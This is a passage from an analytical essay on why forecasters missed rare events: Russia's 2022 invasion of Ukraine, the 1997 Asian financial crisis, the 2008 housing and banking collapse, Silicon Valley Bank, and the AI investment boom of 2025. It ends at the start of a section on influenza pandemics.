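They were largely right that the invasion would not work. Russian forces failed to take Kyiv and had left the north by early April, but they seized a good deal of territory in the south and east, so "no chance" was too strong. Mark Cancian, a former US Marine colonel, argues in CSIS's *Putin's Invasion Was Immoral but Not Irrational* that the outcome was close. Russia might have succeeded if Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had accepted an American offer to flee, if Russian troops had secured Hostomel, or if Western weapons had arrived more slowly. He also points out that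 the Kremlin had some evidence for its optimism. Before the war, Zelensky's approval rating was about 31%, and 40% of Ukrainians said they would not defend the country if Russia attacked. If Cancian is right, the third step was weak from the start, because a reasonable person in Moscow could have expected to win based on the available data.

### Why the expected costs did not stop Putin

The Center's reasoning was typical. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, *Contemporary Security Policy*, 2023) surveyed what experts had published, mostly in English, from late 2021 until the invasion. Most thought an all-out invasion improbable, and a great many argued that this was because it would bring casualties, sanctions and isolation, and threaten Putin's own hold on power. Driedger and Polianskii had thought the same. They call this reasoning "utility-based",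 meaning that it assumes leaders weigh the expected advantages and disadvantages of each option and choose the best.

Driedger and Polianskii find that the experts were right about the harm an invasion would do to Russia, and that the Kremlin had plenty of information about it. Some of this information came from Russian officers. RUSI's *Did Russia's General Staff Miss Warnings of a Hard Campaign in Ukraine?* describes an open letter to Putin, published on 31 January, in which the retired general Leonid Ivashov predicted that thousands or tens of thousands of young people would die on each side. Driedger and Polianskii give two reasons why such information did not prevent the war.

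One is that the Kremlin had become more willing to accept risk. A risk-acceptant leader prefers a gamble to a sure outcome that is worth the same on average. Starting a war is a gamble on whether the other side will resist and how heavy the losses will be. Driedger's own research traces rising acceptance of risk through Russia's attacks on Georgia in 2008, on Crimea and eastern Ukraine from 2014, and on the whole of Ukraine in 2022. Such a leader may attack even while knowing that the war could go badly, which undermines the fourth step of the argument.

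The other is misplaced certainty, which undermines the third step. The Kremlin thought the outcome more predictable, and the likely harm to Russia smaller, than its information justified. Burns said that Putin believed Ukraine was weak and divided, the West distracted and the Russian army capable of a quick victory, and that his few advisers tended to tell him what he wanted to hear. Some of the best evidence is that Russia left large reserves in Western institutions, where Western governments promptly froze them, because this doesn't depend on anyone's later account of Putin's thinking. This mistake also had some basis, since the sanctions imposed after 2014 had largely spared Russian oil and gas, and a new gas pipeline to Germany went ahead.

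Driedger and Polianskii argue that the cost-benefit method was sound and that the forecasts failed because analysts used the wrong values. They say a forecaster can include leaders' taste for risk and mistaken beliefs in the calculation. They add that before 2022 there was little evidence of either, while a good deal of research suggested that Russia's rulers wanted to protect their profits, stay in power and avoid open war where covert methods would do.

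This defence is only partly convincing. A forecaster who can explain any decision afterwards by adjusting the leader's appetite for risk can predict little unless someone measures that appetite beforehand. Driedger and Polianskii acknowledge that nobody had measured the trend before 2022, and the highest point in the later measurement is the invasion itself. They also find that the more successful forecasts considered several causes and were more guarded. That is probably good advice, but anyone who was less sure that an event wouldn't happen will look wiser after it does, whereas in April 2021 the confident forecasters looked better.

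Ivan Timofeev, who heads a Moscow foreign policy institute and was one of the forecasters they surveyed, explained his own mistake similarly. Timofeev (2022) wrote that analysts had correctly assessed the damage a war would do, but had assumed that understanding it would be enough to prevent the war.

Tuncdogan (2025), in *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk*, proposes an indicator that outsiders could have observed, namely how firmly a leader controls the people who might otherwise restrain him. After more than two decades in power, Putin had replaced much of Russia's elite with loyalists, so a failed war was less likely to cost him his position. This is a reason to start from a higher base rate for countries with entrenched leaders, though Tuncdogan concedes that many such leaders remain cautious. Entrenchment does not help predict timing, since Putin was just as entrenched in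 the spring of 2021, when Russia did not invade.

### What the intelligence agencies knew

Unlike outside analysts, American and British intelligence agencies could collect evidence about Putin's intentions. Burns says the United States knew of the planned strike on Kyiv and Hostomel before the invasion and told Zelensky about it. Knowing the plan also helped analysts judge which preparations mattered. If they knew that Putin wanted to take Kyiv in a few days, they had much less reason to wait for a general mobilisation before predicting an invasion.

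Even so, the agencies were unsure for most of the winter. The Intercept reports that in December and January the CIA told the US government that Putin had not yet decided to invade, although he was preparing to. The CIA became convinced only in February that he had decided. By then, according to RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, US intelligence had evidence that Russian commanders had received orders to proceed. On 18 February President Biden said he was "convinced" that Putin had decided to invade, and Russia attacked six days later. An outside analyst who declared war certain in January would have been more certain than the CIA was.

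In December 2021, Kagan and co-authors advised readers to look for "solid evidence" that Putin's thinking had fundamentally changed before taking the apparent invasion plan at face value. But Burns later agreed that only three or four people around Putin knew of the plan, so analysts without secret sources would probably have found no such evidence even if he had changed his mind. Finding none should therefore not have reassured them.

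They could, however, treat the American warnings as evidence. A government might exaggerate to deter Putin, as the Center suspected, and 16 February did pass without an attack. But Washington would look foolish if it kept predicting an invasion that never came, so it was more likely to issue the warnings if it had strong evidence.

### Probabilities in the weeks before

Some forecasters without access to secret information gave an invasion a high probability. *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) records the combined forecast of users of Metaculus, a website where members of the public estimate the chances of future events. They put the chance of an invasion at 35% on 12 December, 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February, 75% on 19 February and 89% on 22 February. While the Center was calling a full-scale invasion unlikely, Metaculus users thought some kind of invasion was about as likely as not.

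The forecasters had much the same public information as everyone else. *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine*, written about a week before the war, lists what influenced them, including Russian units leaving their assembly areas for attack positions, embassies evacuating staff and the US government's certainty. Their median forecast was a 79% chance of invasion, but a version that gave more weight to forecasters with better track records was 65%.

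Other platforms did worse. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022), Manifold's forecast was 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion. The same blog's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) quotes the founder of Insight Prediction, a real-money market, admitting that it was at only 78% on the eve of the war. One event cannot show which platform is better calibrated, since a forecaster who always predicted war would have scored better than all of them.

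The questions were also broader than the one the Center had asked. Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade new territory in 2022, which a limited advance in the Donbas could have satisfied. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine, but troops entering areas that separatists already held would count. These percentages therefore probably overstate how likely forecasters thought an attack on the whole country was. A major strength of the RAND question was that it explicitly counted an unsuccessful or repelled invasion, so forecasters had to estimate the chance of an attempt, whether or not they expected Russia to win.

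The question in a survey of American international relations scholars was also too broad. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, asked 378 scholars between 16 December and 31 January whether Russia would use force against Ukraine's military or in new parts of Ukraine within a year. About 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% did not know. As Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* points out, the question was not specifically about a full-scale invasion, and many people at the time expected something smaller.

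Think tanks were more sceptical, though some collections of their errors are unfair to them. Davlikanova and Kompantseva (2022), in *Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball?*, rated nine assessments from 2021 by how likely they made an invasion sound, and put only two in the "likely" range. But one assessment they rated "unlikely" in the short term, written in April 2021 by Susan Stewart of a German research institute, was about that spring's build-up and was correct.

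In *Ukraine Warcasting*, Scott Alexander noticed that commentators who were right about the invasion tended to be wrong about Ukraine's resistance, and vice versa. The strategist Edward Luttwak correctly said that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily, and concluded that Putin would not try because he "is not a fool". The writers Anatoly Karlin and Richard Hanania expected the invasion but thought Ukrainian resistance would be weak. Alexander discusses only a handful of people, so this may be chance. But there was a similar pattern on Metaculus, where forecasters on the first day of the war put the chance of Kyiv falling by 1 April as high as 90%. Some of these forecasters may have seen the attack coming partly because they shared the Kremlin's mistaken view of how it would go.

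## The Asian financial crisis of 1997

In early July 1997 Thailand stopped defending its currency, the baht, which had stayed between about 25 and 27 to the dollar for thirteen years. By the start of 1998, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a dollar cost 50 to 55 baht. The panic had also spread to Indonesia and South Korea. Few forecasters had expected anything like this. Forecasters had better grounds for reassurance than the analysts of 1973 or 2022, because economists had two theories of why currencies collapse, both fitted earlier crises, and the preconditions in both were missing in Asia.

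### Two ways for a currency to collapse

Both theories concern a government that promises to keep its currency at a fixed price in dollars. When people want to sell the currency, the central bank must either buy it with dollars from its reserves or raise interest rates to make holding it more attractive.

In the first theory, which the economist Paul Krugman published in 1979, the government spends more than it collects and prints money to cover the gap. People exchange the extra money for dollars, so the central bank's reserves shrink. Suppose it has $10 billion and loses $1 billion a year. At that rate the reserves would last ten years, but nobody wants to be holding the currency when they run out. Investors therefore sell before then, as soon as the reserves are low enough for a rush to exhaust them. The preconditions are budget deficits and rapid money creation, usually with high inflation.

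In the second theory, which Maurice Obstfeld set out in 1994, the government could keep the exchange rate fixed but decides that doing so would harm the economy too much. High interest rates protect the currency but also destroy jobs, so a government facing high unemployment may prefer to cut rates and let the currency fall. If investors suspect this, they demand still higher rates, which makes the defence more painful and can bring about the devaluation they feared. Britain left the European system of fixed exchange rates in 1992 in roughly this way. The main precondition is unemployment high enough to tempt the government to devalue.

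Glick compared both theories with the data in *Thoughts on the Origins of the Asia Crisis* (1998). The table gives his averages for 1995–96 and public debt figures from Furman and Stiglitz's *Economic Crises* (1998).

| | Thailand | South Korea | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget surplus, % of GDP | 2.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Public debt, % of GDP | 3.6 | 8.6 | 24.1 |
| Inflation, % a year | 5.8 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
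| Economic growth, % a year | 7.2 | 8.0 | 8.1 |

Glick found no substantial unemployment in any of these countries, and the IMF put Thailand's unemployment rate at about 3.5% in mid-1997. The money supply was growing fairly fast, by 27% a year in Indonesia, but Glick did not consider this runaway growth. None of the three governments needed to print money to pay its bills, or had much reason to stop defending its exchange rate in order to create jobs.

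### What forecasters expected

In June 1997, the average private forecast for growth in 1998 was 6% for Thailand, 6% for South Korea and 8% for Indonesia. Thirteen months later, Glick reports, the forecasts for 1998 were −7%, −4% and −15%.

According to Furman and Stiglitz, the Thai and Indonesian economies grew every year from 1966 to 1996, and South Korea's shrank only in 1980. An optimist who predicted growth every year in all three countries would have been wrong once in about ninety forecasts.

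Base rates would not have caused much alarm either. Furman and Stiglitz cite a count of at least 87 countries that had suffered a currency crisis since 1975, defined as a currency's fall of more than 25% in a year, much steeper than its fall the year before. With roughly 180 countries, that is at least 2% per country per year. They count at least ten countries in twenty years in which a currency crisis and a banking crisis began together, or about 0.3% per country per year. A forecast that a particular country would avoid a crisis in a particular year was therefore very likely to be right.

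The usual indicators reassured the IMF. *Recent Bailouts and Reform of the International Monetary Fund* quotes Karin Lissakers, a member of its executive board, saying that Asia's economic fundamentals before the crisis "by conventional definition looked strong". In 2003 the IMF's own evaluation office reviewed the internal papers and found that staff had noticed Indonesia's weak banks and growing foreign debt, but had underestimated how much of the debt was short-term. In early 1997, the prevailing view was that South Korea's financial sector had potentially very serious problems, but that there was no risk they would drive foreign money out of the country.

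This confidence continued after the baht fell. Asked about a forecast of zero growth in Thailand that year, Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, told reporters, "We don't see it going to zero," according to the Mail & Guardian. In September, IMF staff rated South Korea's risk of a currency crisis as only "moderate", partly because the won did not seem overvalued. Their worst scenario had the economy growing by 4.5% in 1998, but it shrank by 6.7%. A mission in October concluded that South Korea was "relatively well equipped" to handle more pressure, but the country asked for a rescue within about six weeks.

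The evaluators criticised the staff for putting more effort into estimating how likely a shock was than into working out its effects. If the staff had asked what would happen if foreign banks stopped renewing their loans, they might have discovered much sooner how few dollars South Korea had.

### Debts in dollars, income in baht

The danger came from private borrowing. Companies and banks across the region had borrowed heavily in dollars, and much of the debt was due within a year. Furman and Stiglitz report that in 1996, short-term interest rates were four percentage points higher in Thailand than in the United States. A Thai firm that borrowed in dollars saved the difference as long as the exchange rate held, and many firms did not pay for protection against a devaluation.

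South Korea's rules also pushed borrowers toward short-term foreign debt, because the government let banks borrow abroad for short periods while still restricting long-term loans and bonds. According to the IMF evaluation, 24 merchant banks opened between 1994 and 1996 to profit from this kind of business.

Some of the facts that reassured forecasters had also helped to create the danger. Fast growth attracted foreign lenders, and a stable currency made dollar debts look safe. Corbett, Irwin and Vines (1999), in *From Asian Miracle to Asian Crisis*, argue that the boom made the region vulnerable, because governments opened their economies to foreign money while keeping fixed exchange rates and implicit guarantees to lenders.

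Suppose a Thai firm has assets worth 200 million baht and owes $5 million. At 25 baht to the dollar, its debt is 125 million baht and its net worth is 75 million. At 50 baht, its debt is 250 million and its net worth is minus 50 million, although it has the same buildings and customers. It becomes insolvent once a dollar costs more than 40 baht.

A foreign bank that sees this coming will not renew the loan. The firm must then sell baht to buy dollars, which weakens the baht further and harms every other firm with dollar debts. It also stops investing, so the economy slows and other investors have a reason to leave. Now add two more firms with the same assets, one owing $6 million and the other $4 million. Their net worth, in millions of baht, depends on the exchange rate:

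| Baht per dollar | Firm owing $6m | Firm owing $5m | Firm owing $4m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 34 | −4 | 30 | 64 |
| 41 | −46 | −5 | 36 |
| 51 | −106 | −55 | −4 |

Suppose bad news moves the rate from 25 to 34. The most indebted firm becomes insolvent, and its lenders pull out. If their withdrawal pushes the rate to 41, the second firm fails. If the second firm's lenders then push the rate to 51, the third fails too. The size of each push is invented, but the pattern is general. If the bad news had moved the rate only to 33, all three firms would have stayed solvent and the process need not have started.

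*Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (Krugman 1999) presents a formal model of this process. Krugman's *Analytical Afterthoughts on the Asian Crisis* presents a simpler version, in which an economy can settle in either of two states, one with a normal exchange rate and healthy firms, the other with a very weak currency and bankrupt firms. A loss of confidence can move it from the first to the second. A weaker currency normally helps an economy by boosting exports, but over the middle range of exchange rates it hurts indebted firms more than it helps exporters.

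A central bank can stop the process if it has enough dollars to cover the loans foreigners refuse to renew. By mid-1997, according to Glick, short-term debts to foreign banks were 148% of reserves in Thailand, 174% in Indonesia and 211% in South Korea. South Korea's true position was worse because its official reserves included dollars the central bank had already advanced to Korean banks' branches abroad. When the IMF team arrived in late November, it found only about $7 billion in usable reserves. An IMF loan of $21 billion did not stop the won's fall. The turning point came on 24 December, when the IMF sped up its payments, the government strengthened its reforms and the big foreign banks agreed to keep renewing their loans.

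### Were the old preconditions really missing?

Krugman first explained the crisis in *What Happened to Asia?* (January 1998), where he blamed reckless lending by banks and finance companies whose creditors expected the government to rescue them. For example, a financier with $100 million of other people's money might have a choice between a safe investment that will return $107 million and a gamble with equal chances of returning $120 million or $80 million. The gamble is worse because it only breaks even on average. But a financier who can walk away from losses gains $20 million half the time and loses nothing otherwise, for an average gain of $10 million, compared with $7 million from the safe investment.

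Corsetti, Pesenti and Roubini (2001) argue similarly in *Fundamental Determinants of the Asian Crisis* that the expected rescues amounted to a public debt that did not appear in the budget figures until the crisis came. If they are right, governments had more obligations than they could meet, so the first theory's precondition was partly present all along and economists had measured it badly. The answer in the dispute over the Libyan aircraft in Egypt in 1973 also depended on what counted as meeting the condition.

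By 1999 Krugman had come to doubt this explanation. Foreigners had also been buying shares and property in Asia, which no government guaranteed, and most of the bad loans were a result of the crisis. Trouble had also spread quickly between countries with few economic links, which persuaded him that a loss of confidence could bring down an economy that might otherwise have survived. He had argued in 1996 that such crises would be rare, but now wrote, "I was wrong; Maury Obstfeld was right."

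South Korea's recovery is some evidence for the later view. Its economy grew by 10.9% in 1999, which would be surprising if most of its earlier investment had been worthless. But a panic still needs an underlying weakness, and the size of the dollar debts was a real one, even if the lending behind them was mostly sound.

### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Some economists had warned of trouble. Krugman recalls that a year or two before the baht fell, he and others pointed out that current account deficits in Southeast Asia were at least as high as Latin America's in 1994, when Mexico's currency collapsed. Thailand's averaged 8.4% of GDP in 1995–96. Glick lists other bad signs in Thailand: exports fell by 1% in 1996 after two years of growth above 20%, share prices dropped by 40% that year, and sixteen finance companies suspended operations in May 1997. A few economists had described parts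 of the new pathway. Corbett and colleagues credit a 1993 paper by Michael Dooley with arguing that government guarantees to investors in Asia could end in a crisis once the money to honour them ran out.

Corsetti and colleagues think the weaknesses were visible in the data. The countries that came under attack in 1997 had, as a group, the largest current account deficits in the region throughout the 1990s. Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong had surpluses and larger reserves, and suffered much less. But Corsetti and colleagues chose these indicators already knowing which countries had crashed, so this was not an out-of-sample test.

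On the other side, Radelet and Sachs (1998), in *The Onset of the East Asian Financial Crisis*, accept that the region had significant problems but deny that they were severe enough to explain such a collapse. They call it the "least anticipated financial crisis in years". The region also only partly resembled Mexico, whose currency, after adjusting for inflation, had risen by almost 40% before it crashed, more than most of the Asian currencies had. A warning based on current account deficits above 4% of GDP would also have flagged Chile and Peru in 1996, but Corsetti and colleagues rank neither among the countries worst hit in 1997.

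The two sides are partly arguing about different forecasts. A devaluation in Thailand was foreseeable, and Furman and Stiglitz, who otherwise think the optimism was reasonable, agree that Thailand's exchange rate policy looked unsustainable by early 1997. A slump this deep, spreading as far as South Korea, was harder to foresee. Krugman admits that even the pessimists expected an ordinary currency crisis followed by "at most a modest downturn". He still thinks the old theories were useful, because people who knew them forecast better than those who did not.

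### The precondition added afterwards

Once the old theories had failed to fit, economists began to include short-term foreign debt relative to reserves in their explanations. None of the pre-crisis statistical models that researchers later tested on 1997 had included it. Glick's figures show how it changed in the five countries he studied:

| Short-term foreign debt as % of reserves | Mid-1990 | Mid-1994 | Mid-1997 |
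|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 54 | 101 | 148 |
| South Korea | 115 | 165 | 211 |
| Indonesia | not available | 177 | 174 |
| Malaysia | 23 | 26 | 63 |
| Philippines | 342 | 41 | 86 |

In Thailand and South Korea the ratio rose steadily before the crisis. But Indonesia's was already 177% three years earlier, so a high ratio could last for years without a collapse.

A low ratio did not guarantee safety either. Malaysia's central bank had restricted short-term foreign borrowing, and the country never came close to default. Yet Furman and Stiglitz judged its crisis as severe as South Korea's or Thailand's, both in how far its currency fell and in how badly forecasters expected its economy to do in 1998. Even an economist who had known about the new precondition in advance would have wrongly concluded that Malaysia was safe if they had relied on it alone.

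## House prices, banks and the crisis of 2008

American house prices peaked in 2006 and had fallen by roughly 20% by May 2008. Mortgage losses crippled several of the world's largest banks, and the United States entered its worst recession since the 1930s. Officials had thought house prices were very unlikely to fall nationwide, mainly because they had not done so since the Great Depression. They had also expected any losses to stay in a few overheated cities.

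### "Never" on a nationwide basis

On 29 July 2005, a CNBC interviewer asked Ben Bernanke, then the chief White House economist, what the worst case would be if house prices fell across the country. Bernanke called such a fall "a pretty unlikely possibility", according to the transcript in CEPR's *Federal Reserve Board Chairman Ben Bernanke's Greatest Hits*. That evening, the blog Calculated Risk (2005) quoted him in *Bernanke* as saying, "We've never had a decline in housing prices on a nationwide basis."

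Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, America's central bank), had told Congress in June that the country had "only loosely connected local markets" for housing, according to testimony reproduced on the blog gaurav1 (2005). That month Jack Guynn of the Atlanta Fed described the boom in his region as an accident waiting to happen, but thought that local excesses "probably do not represent systemic national risk", according to Salon's *Alan Greenspan's housing bubble coffee break* (2011). According to remarks printed in the Journal of Accountancy in 2005, local losses had also become less dangerous because banks now operated nationwide and investors everywhere held pieces of the mortgages.

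Bernanke became chairman of the Fed in 2006. That September, its staff still did not project large nationwide falls in house prices, according to Calculated Risk's *FOMC 2006 Transcripts* (2012). MPR News' *Documents show how Fed missed housing bust* (2012) reports that Bernanke was often the most worried person at the Fed's meetings that year, but that nobody there foresaw the scale of the damage.

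By March 2007 many subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records) had fallen behind on their payments. Bernanke told Congress that the effect on the wider economy "seems likely to be contained". He explained in *The economic outlook* (2007) that variable-rate subprime loans made up slightly less than 10% of outstanding mortgages and that most other borrowers were still paying, but he listed a deeper housing slump and wider spillovers as risks. In June Janet Yellen, then head of the San Francisco Fed, called housing a "600-pound gorilla in the room", according to the Hartford Business Journal.

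### What thirty good years could show

Fed economists presented the history of house prices at a meeting in June 2005, and their slides are in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2005). The main national index showed prices rising throughout 1976–2004, although the annual increase shrank to 0.2% at the end of 1990. A second index, for new homes, showed declines in four quarters, none larger than 0.6%. Local falls were much larger. In the three years after late 1989, inflation-adjusted prices fell by 16% in New York and 12% in San Francisco.

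Thirty years is a short record for a rare event. Even if the risk of a fall had been 5% a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would have been about one in five. The period also included only four recessions, so the housing market had seldom been under much strain.

Inflation had helped to keep falls in dollar house prices out of the historical record. Case (2008) recalls that many observers expected a sharp drop in the early 1980s, but prices stayed flat from 1981 to 1984. Adjusted for inflation, they were still well below their 1980 peak in 1985. Suppose that houses cost 20% more than rents justify, which the Fed's economists thought possible in 2005, and that rents rise with inflation. If house prices stay flat, rents catch up in two years at 10% inflation, about the rate in 1981, but take almost eight years at 2.4%, the rate in early 2007. A correction in 2006 was therefore much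 more likely than one in the early 1980s to involve a fall in dollar prices, which are the prices that matter to someone with a mortgage.

The boom also had no precedent in the record. In the Fed's slides, the ratio of house prices to rents was about 27, compared with an earlier peak of about 24 in 1979. A writer at CEPR, a Washington think tank, recalls economists dismissing a nationwide fall because nobody had seen one, even though the nationwide run-up was also unprecedented.

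### What the banks had calculated

Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, asked why professional investors had bought so many loans that went bad. Investors might have underestimated how many borrowers would default if prices fell, or they might have underestimated the chance of a fall. The study separates the two possibilities by writing the growth in foreclosures as a product:

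growth in foreclosures = (extra foreclosures for a given change in prices) × (change in prices over time)

To test the first factor, Gerardi and colleagues fitted models to data from before 2005, then entered the house prices that followed. One model used records of Massachusetts homeowners from 2000 to 2004, when hardly any owed more than their home was worth. It predicted about 85% of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who bought with subprime mortgages in 2004, and 63% among those who bought in 2005. A version fitted to data from 1990–2004 predicted only a third of the foreclosures among the 2005 buyers. Still, someone who had known what prices would do could have foreseen a large rise in foreclosures.

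The banks' research reports show that many analysts did understand this. The table gives the expected losses on a pool of new subprime loans, as a share of the money lent. It comes from an August 2005 report that Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) attribute to Lehman Brothers.

| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
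| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Over the next three years house prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. Foote and colleagues put the eventual losses on such loans at about 22%, so the analysts had been roughly right about the losses a crash would cause.

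One crash cannot prove that 5% was too low, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. A better criticism is that the probabilities in the whole table were skewed towards rising prices. The analysts gave an 80% chance to growth of about 5% a year or more, yet from 1975 to 2000 prices had risen only a little over 1% a year after inflation.

The low probability given to a meltdown mattered much more to some investors than to others. On Lehman's figures, the average loss was about 6%. Raising the probability of a meltdown from 5% to 25%, and cutting that of the base case to 30%, would have increased the average loss only to about 8.3%. But an investor holding a bond that only a meltdown could destroy would have faced five times the risk.

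In December 2005, analysts at another bank argued from absent preconditions that the risk of a national decline in house prices was "remote". They wrote that each regional fall had coincided with a deep regional recession, and that few economists were predicting a recession. But prices fell before the recession, which began only in December 2007.

The rating agency Standard & Poor's took a crash more seriously but misjudged its effects. In its September 2005 scenario, house prices fell by 30% for half of the loans and by 10% for the rest. The agency predicted losses of only 5.8% and no downgrades of bonds it had rated investment grade. Analysts at one bank objected that they had estimated losses more than twice as high for the same scenario.

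### How lending changed the meaning of the record

Mortgage losses were low before 2006 because house prices were rising. A borrower who could not keep up the payments could sell the house or take out a new loan against its higher value. Gerardi and colleagues cite an April 2006 bank report that compared loans in different cities. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88% since the loans began, 2% of borrowers were behind on their payments. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6%, 20% were behind. So even a long pause in price growth could cause serious losses.

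Meanwhile, lenders had been making more loans to borrowers who would need that way out. High-cost loans, a common measure of subprime lending, rose from 11.5% of new home-purchase loans in 2004 to 24.6% in 2005, although incomplete reporting may have made the 2004 figure too low. More subprime borrowers were also borrowing nearly the full price of the house. A price fall that most borrowers could have survived in 1990 would therefore do more harm in 2006.

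People noticed the change but did not draw this conclusion. Federal Financial Analytics (2006) summarizes a Senate hearing at which a witness said the structure of mortgage lending was vastly different from the past, but expected that the outcome would not be drastically different. In 2005, the Fed's economists estimated that a 30% fall in prices would leave about 35% of borrowers owing more than their homes were worth. But they forecast slower growth, and David Stockton, a senior Fed economist, did not necessarily see "profound consequences" for policy, according to Institutional Investor's *Minutes Show Fed Underestimated Housing Risk*.

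Economists disagree about how much looser lending standards contributed to the foreclosures. Foote and colleagues point out that loans with no deposit or no proof of income had existed for decades, and Gerardi and colleagues find that looser standards alone cannot explain the foreclosures. But when Corbae and Quintin, in *Leverage and the Foreclosure Crisis*, simulated the same price crash under the older lending standards, foreclosures rose only 35% as much as they actually did. These results are compatible if most of the harm comes from falling prices and small deposits in combination. After a 15% fall, a borrower who put down 20% can still sell the house and repay the loan, but one who put down nothing cannot.

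### From bad mortgages to a run

Mortgage losses became a general crisis partly because of how banks had packaged the loans. A bank would pool a few thousand mortgages and sell bonds funded by the borrowers' payments. It divided the bonds into slices, and the lowest slice took the first losses. The top slice, rated AAA, often lost nothing until losses passed 20% of the pool. If half of the money lent was recovered on each foreclosed house, 40% of the borrowers could lose their homes before the AAA investors lost any money.

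This protection mostly worked. Foote and colleagues report that investors lost money on fewer than 10% of the AAA slices issued in 2006. The disaster came from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which banks made by collecting 90 to 100 of the lower slices from different pools and cutting that collection into new slices. About 90% of the AAA slices of CDOs issued in 2006 lost money.

The safety of a CDO depended on whether the assets it held would fail together. Suppose it holds 100 of the lower slices, each with a 10% chance of failing, and its own AAA slice loses money only if more than 25 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the AAA slice loses money about four times in a million. If all 100 fail together whenever house prices fall nationwide, it loses money 10% of the time. CDO analysts estimated the links between failures from past market data, and found them weak because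 the data included no national fall. In relying on these estimates, the ratings assumed, as Greenspan had in his testimony, that trouble in one local market would be largely unrelated to trouble in another.

Other people in the same firms recognised the risk. Mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the lower slices that went into CDOs. UBS still issued CDOs and invested heavily in them, and by June 2008 it had lost $38 billion on mortgages.

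Wall Street firms had often kept the supposedly safest parts of the CDOs they created, and they relied heavily on short-term loans to finance their holdings. A firm with $100 billion of mortgage securities might borrow $97 billion against them and have to renew the loan every day. If its lenders become nervous and will lend only $90 billion, it has to find $7 billion by the next morning. It may have to sell securities, which lowers their price and makes lenders nervous about every other firm that owns them. Deposit insurance didn't cover these loans, so lenders had good reason to stop lending early.

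The investment bank Bear Stearns suffered such a run in March 2008 and had to sell itself to JPMorgan. In June, officials at a Federal Reserve (2008) meeting heard that Lehman's short-term lenders had "generally proved to be patient", and that many cited the Fed's new emergency lending as a reason. They stopped being patient in September, when Lehman went bankrupt and the panic spread to lenders of all kinds.

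Banks with large losses also lent less to everyone else. Hatzius (2008) estimated that if house prices fell another 15%, mortgage losses would total about $750 billion over 2007–12, and that the crisis could cut American growth by 2.6 percentage points a year in 2008 and 2009. The internet crash after 2000 had destroyed far more wealth without causing a banking crisis. The mortgage losses did more harm because so many fell on firms that had borrowed heavily and had to keep renewing their loans. Bernanke's point that subprime loans were a small share of the market did not account for this borrowing.

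### The IMF's blind spot

After the Asian crisis of 1997 the IMF began a regular exercise to identify countries vulnerable to a crisis. In a 2011 review of why the IMF had missed the crisis of 2008, its Independent Evaluation Office found that the exercise had covered only emerging economies, even though some members of the IMF's board wanted rich countries included. Staff generally believed that a major financial crisis in a large advanced economy was unlikely, and the office partly blamed groupthink for the failure to question this belief. The IMF's financial stability reports had mentioned many of the right risks, but in general terms and alongside an upbeat forecast for the world economy.

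### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had few bad loans when it failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term government-backed bonds, which were almost certain to be repaid but lost value when interest rates rose. A ten-year bond paying 1.5%, for instance, loses about a fifth of its value if new bonds pay 4%. On 8 March the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers, mostly technology companies with deposits far above the insured limit, withdrew $42 billion the next day and were set to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank. The two sums together were more than 80% of its deposits. Someone who checked only for bad loans like those of 2008 would have judged the bank safe. But rising interest rates had caused similar trouble before, helping to make more than half of America's savings and loan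 associations insolvent in the 1980s.

### The AI investment boom

In 2025 officials gave similar reassurances about companies' heavy spending on AI. In October the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that the boom might end in a bust like the one in 2000, but that a wider financial crisis was unlikely because companies were not funding their investment with debt. Later that month the Fed's chairman, Jerome Powell, said the boom differed from the dot-com bubble because the highly valued companies had earnings.

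Low debt and high profits protect against different things. High profits make a collapse in share prices less likely but don't rule it out. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the early internet, was very profitable in 2000, but its shares still lost more than 80% of their value. A company's profits can also depend on spending by an unprofitable customer. OpenAI, one of the biggest buyers of computing power, was losing money in November 2025 when its chief executive put its spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

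Low debt makes a collapse in share prices less likely to spread to banks and other lenders. The contrast between 2000 and 2008 supports Gourinchas on this point, but debt was already rising. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over the next five years. It expected about half to come from outside the big technology companies' own cash flow, mostly as debt, and warned that losses on this lending could make a fall in share prices more dangerous for the financial system. If companies borrow that much, the low debt of 2025 will be a poor reason to expect a harmless bust a few years later.

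## Influenza pandemics that did and did not come

Influenza specialists had even fewer cases to learn from than the economists who studied house prices. They inferred from the twentieth century's three recognised pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968, that the next one would need a virus of a subtype new to people, probably from birds in Asia. It came in 2009 from pigs in North America, and its subtype had been infecting people for decades. Specialists had made the opposite mistake in 1976, when a virus at an American army base seemed to meet every condition for a pandemic but then disappeared.

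### A new subtype from Asia

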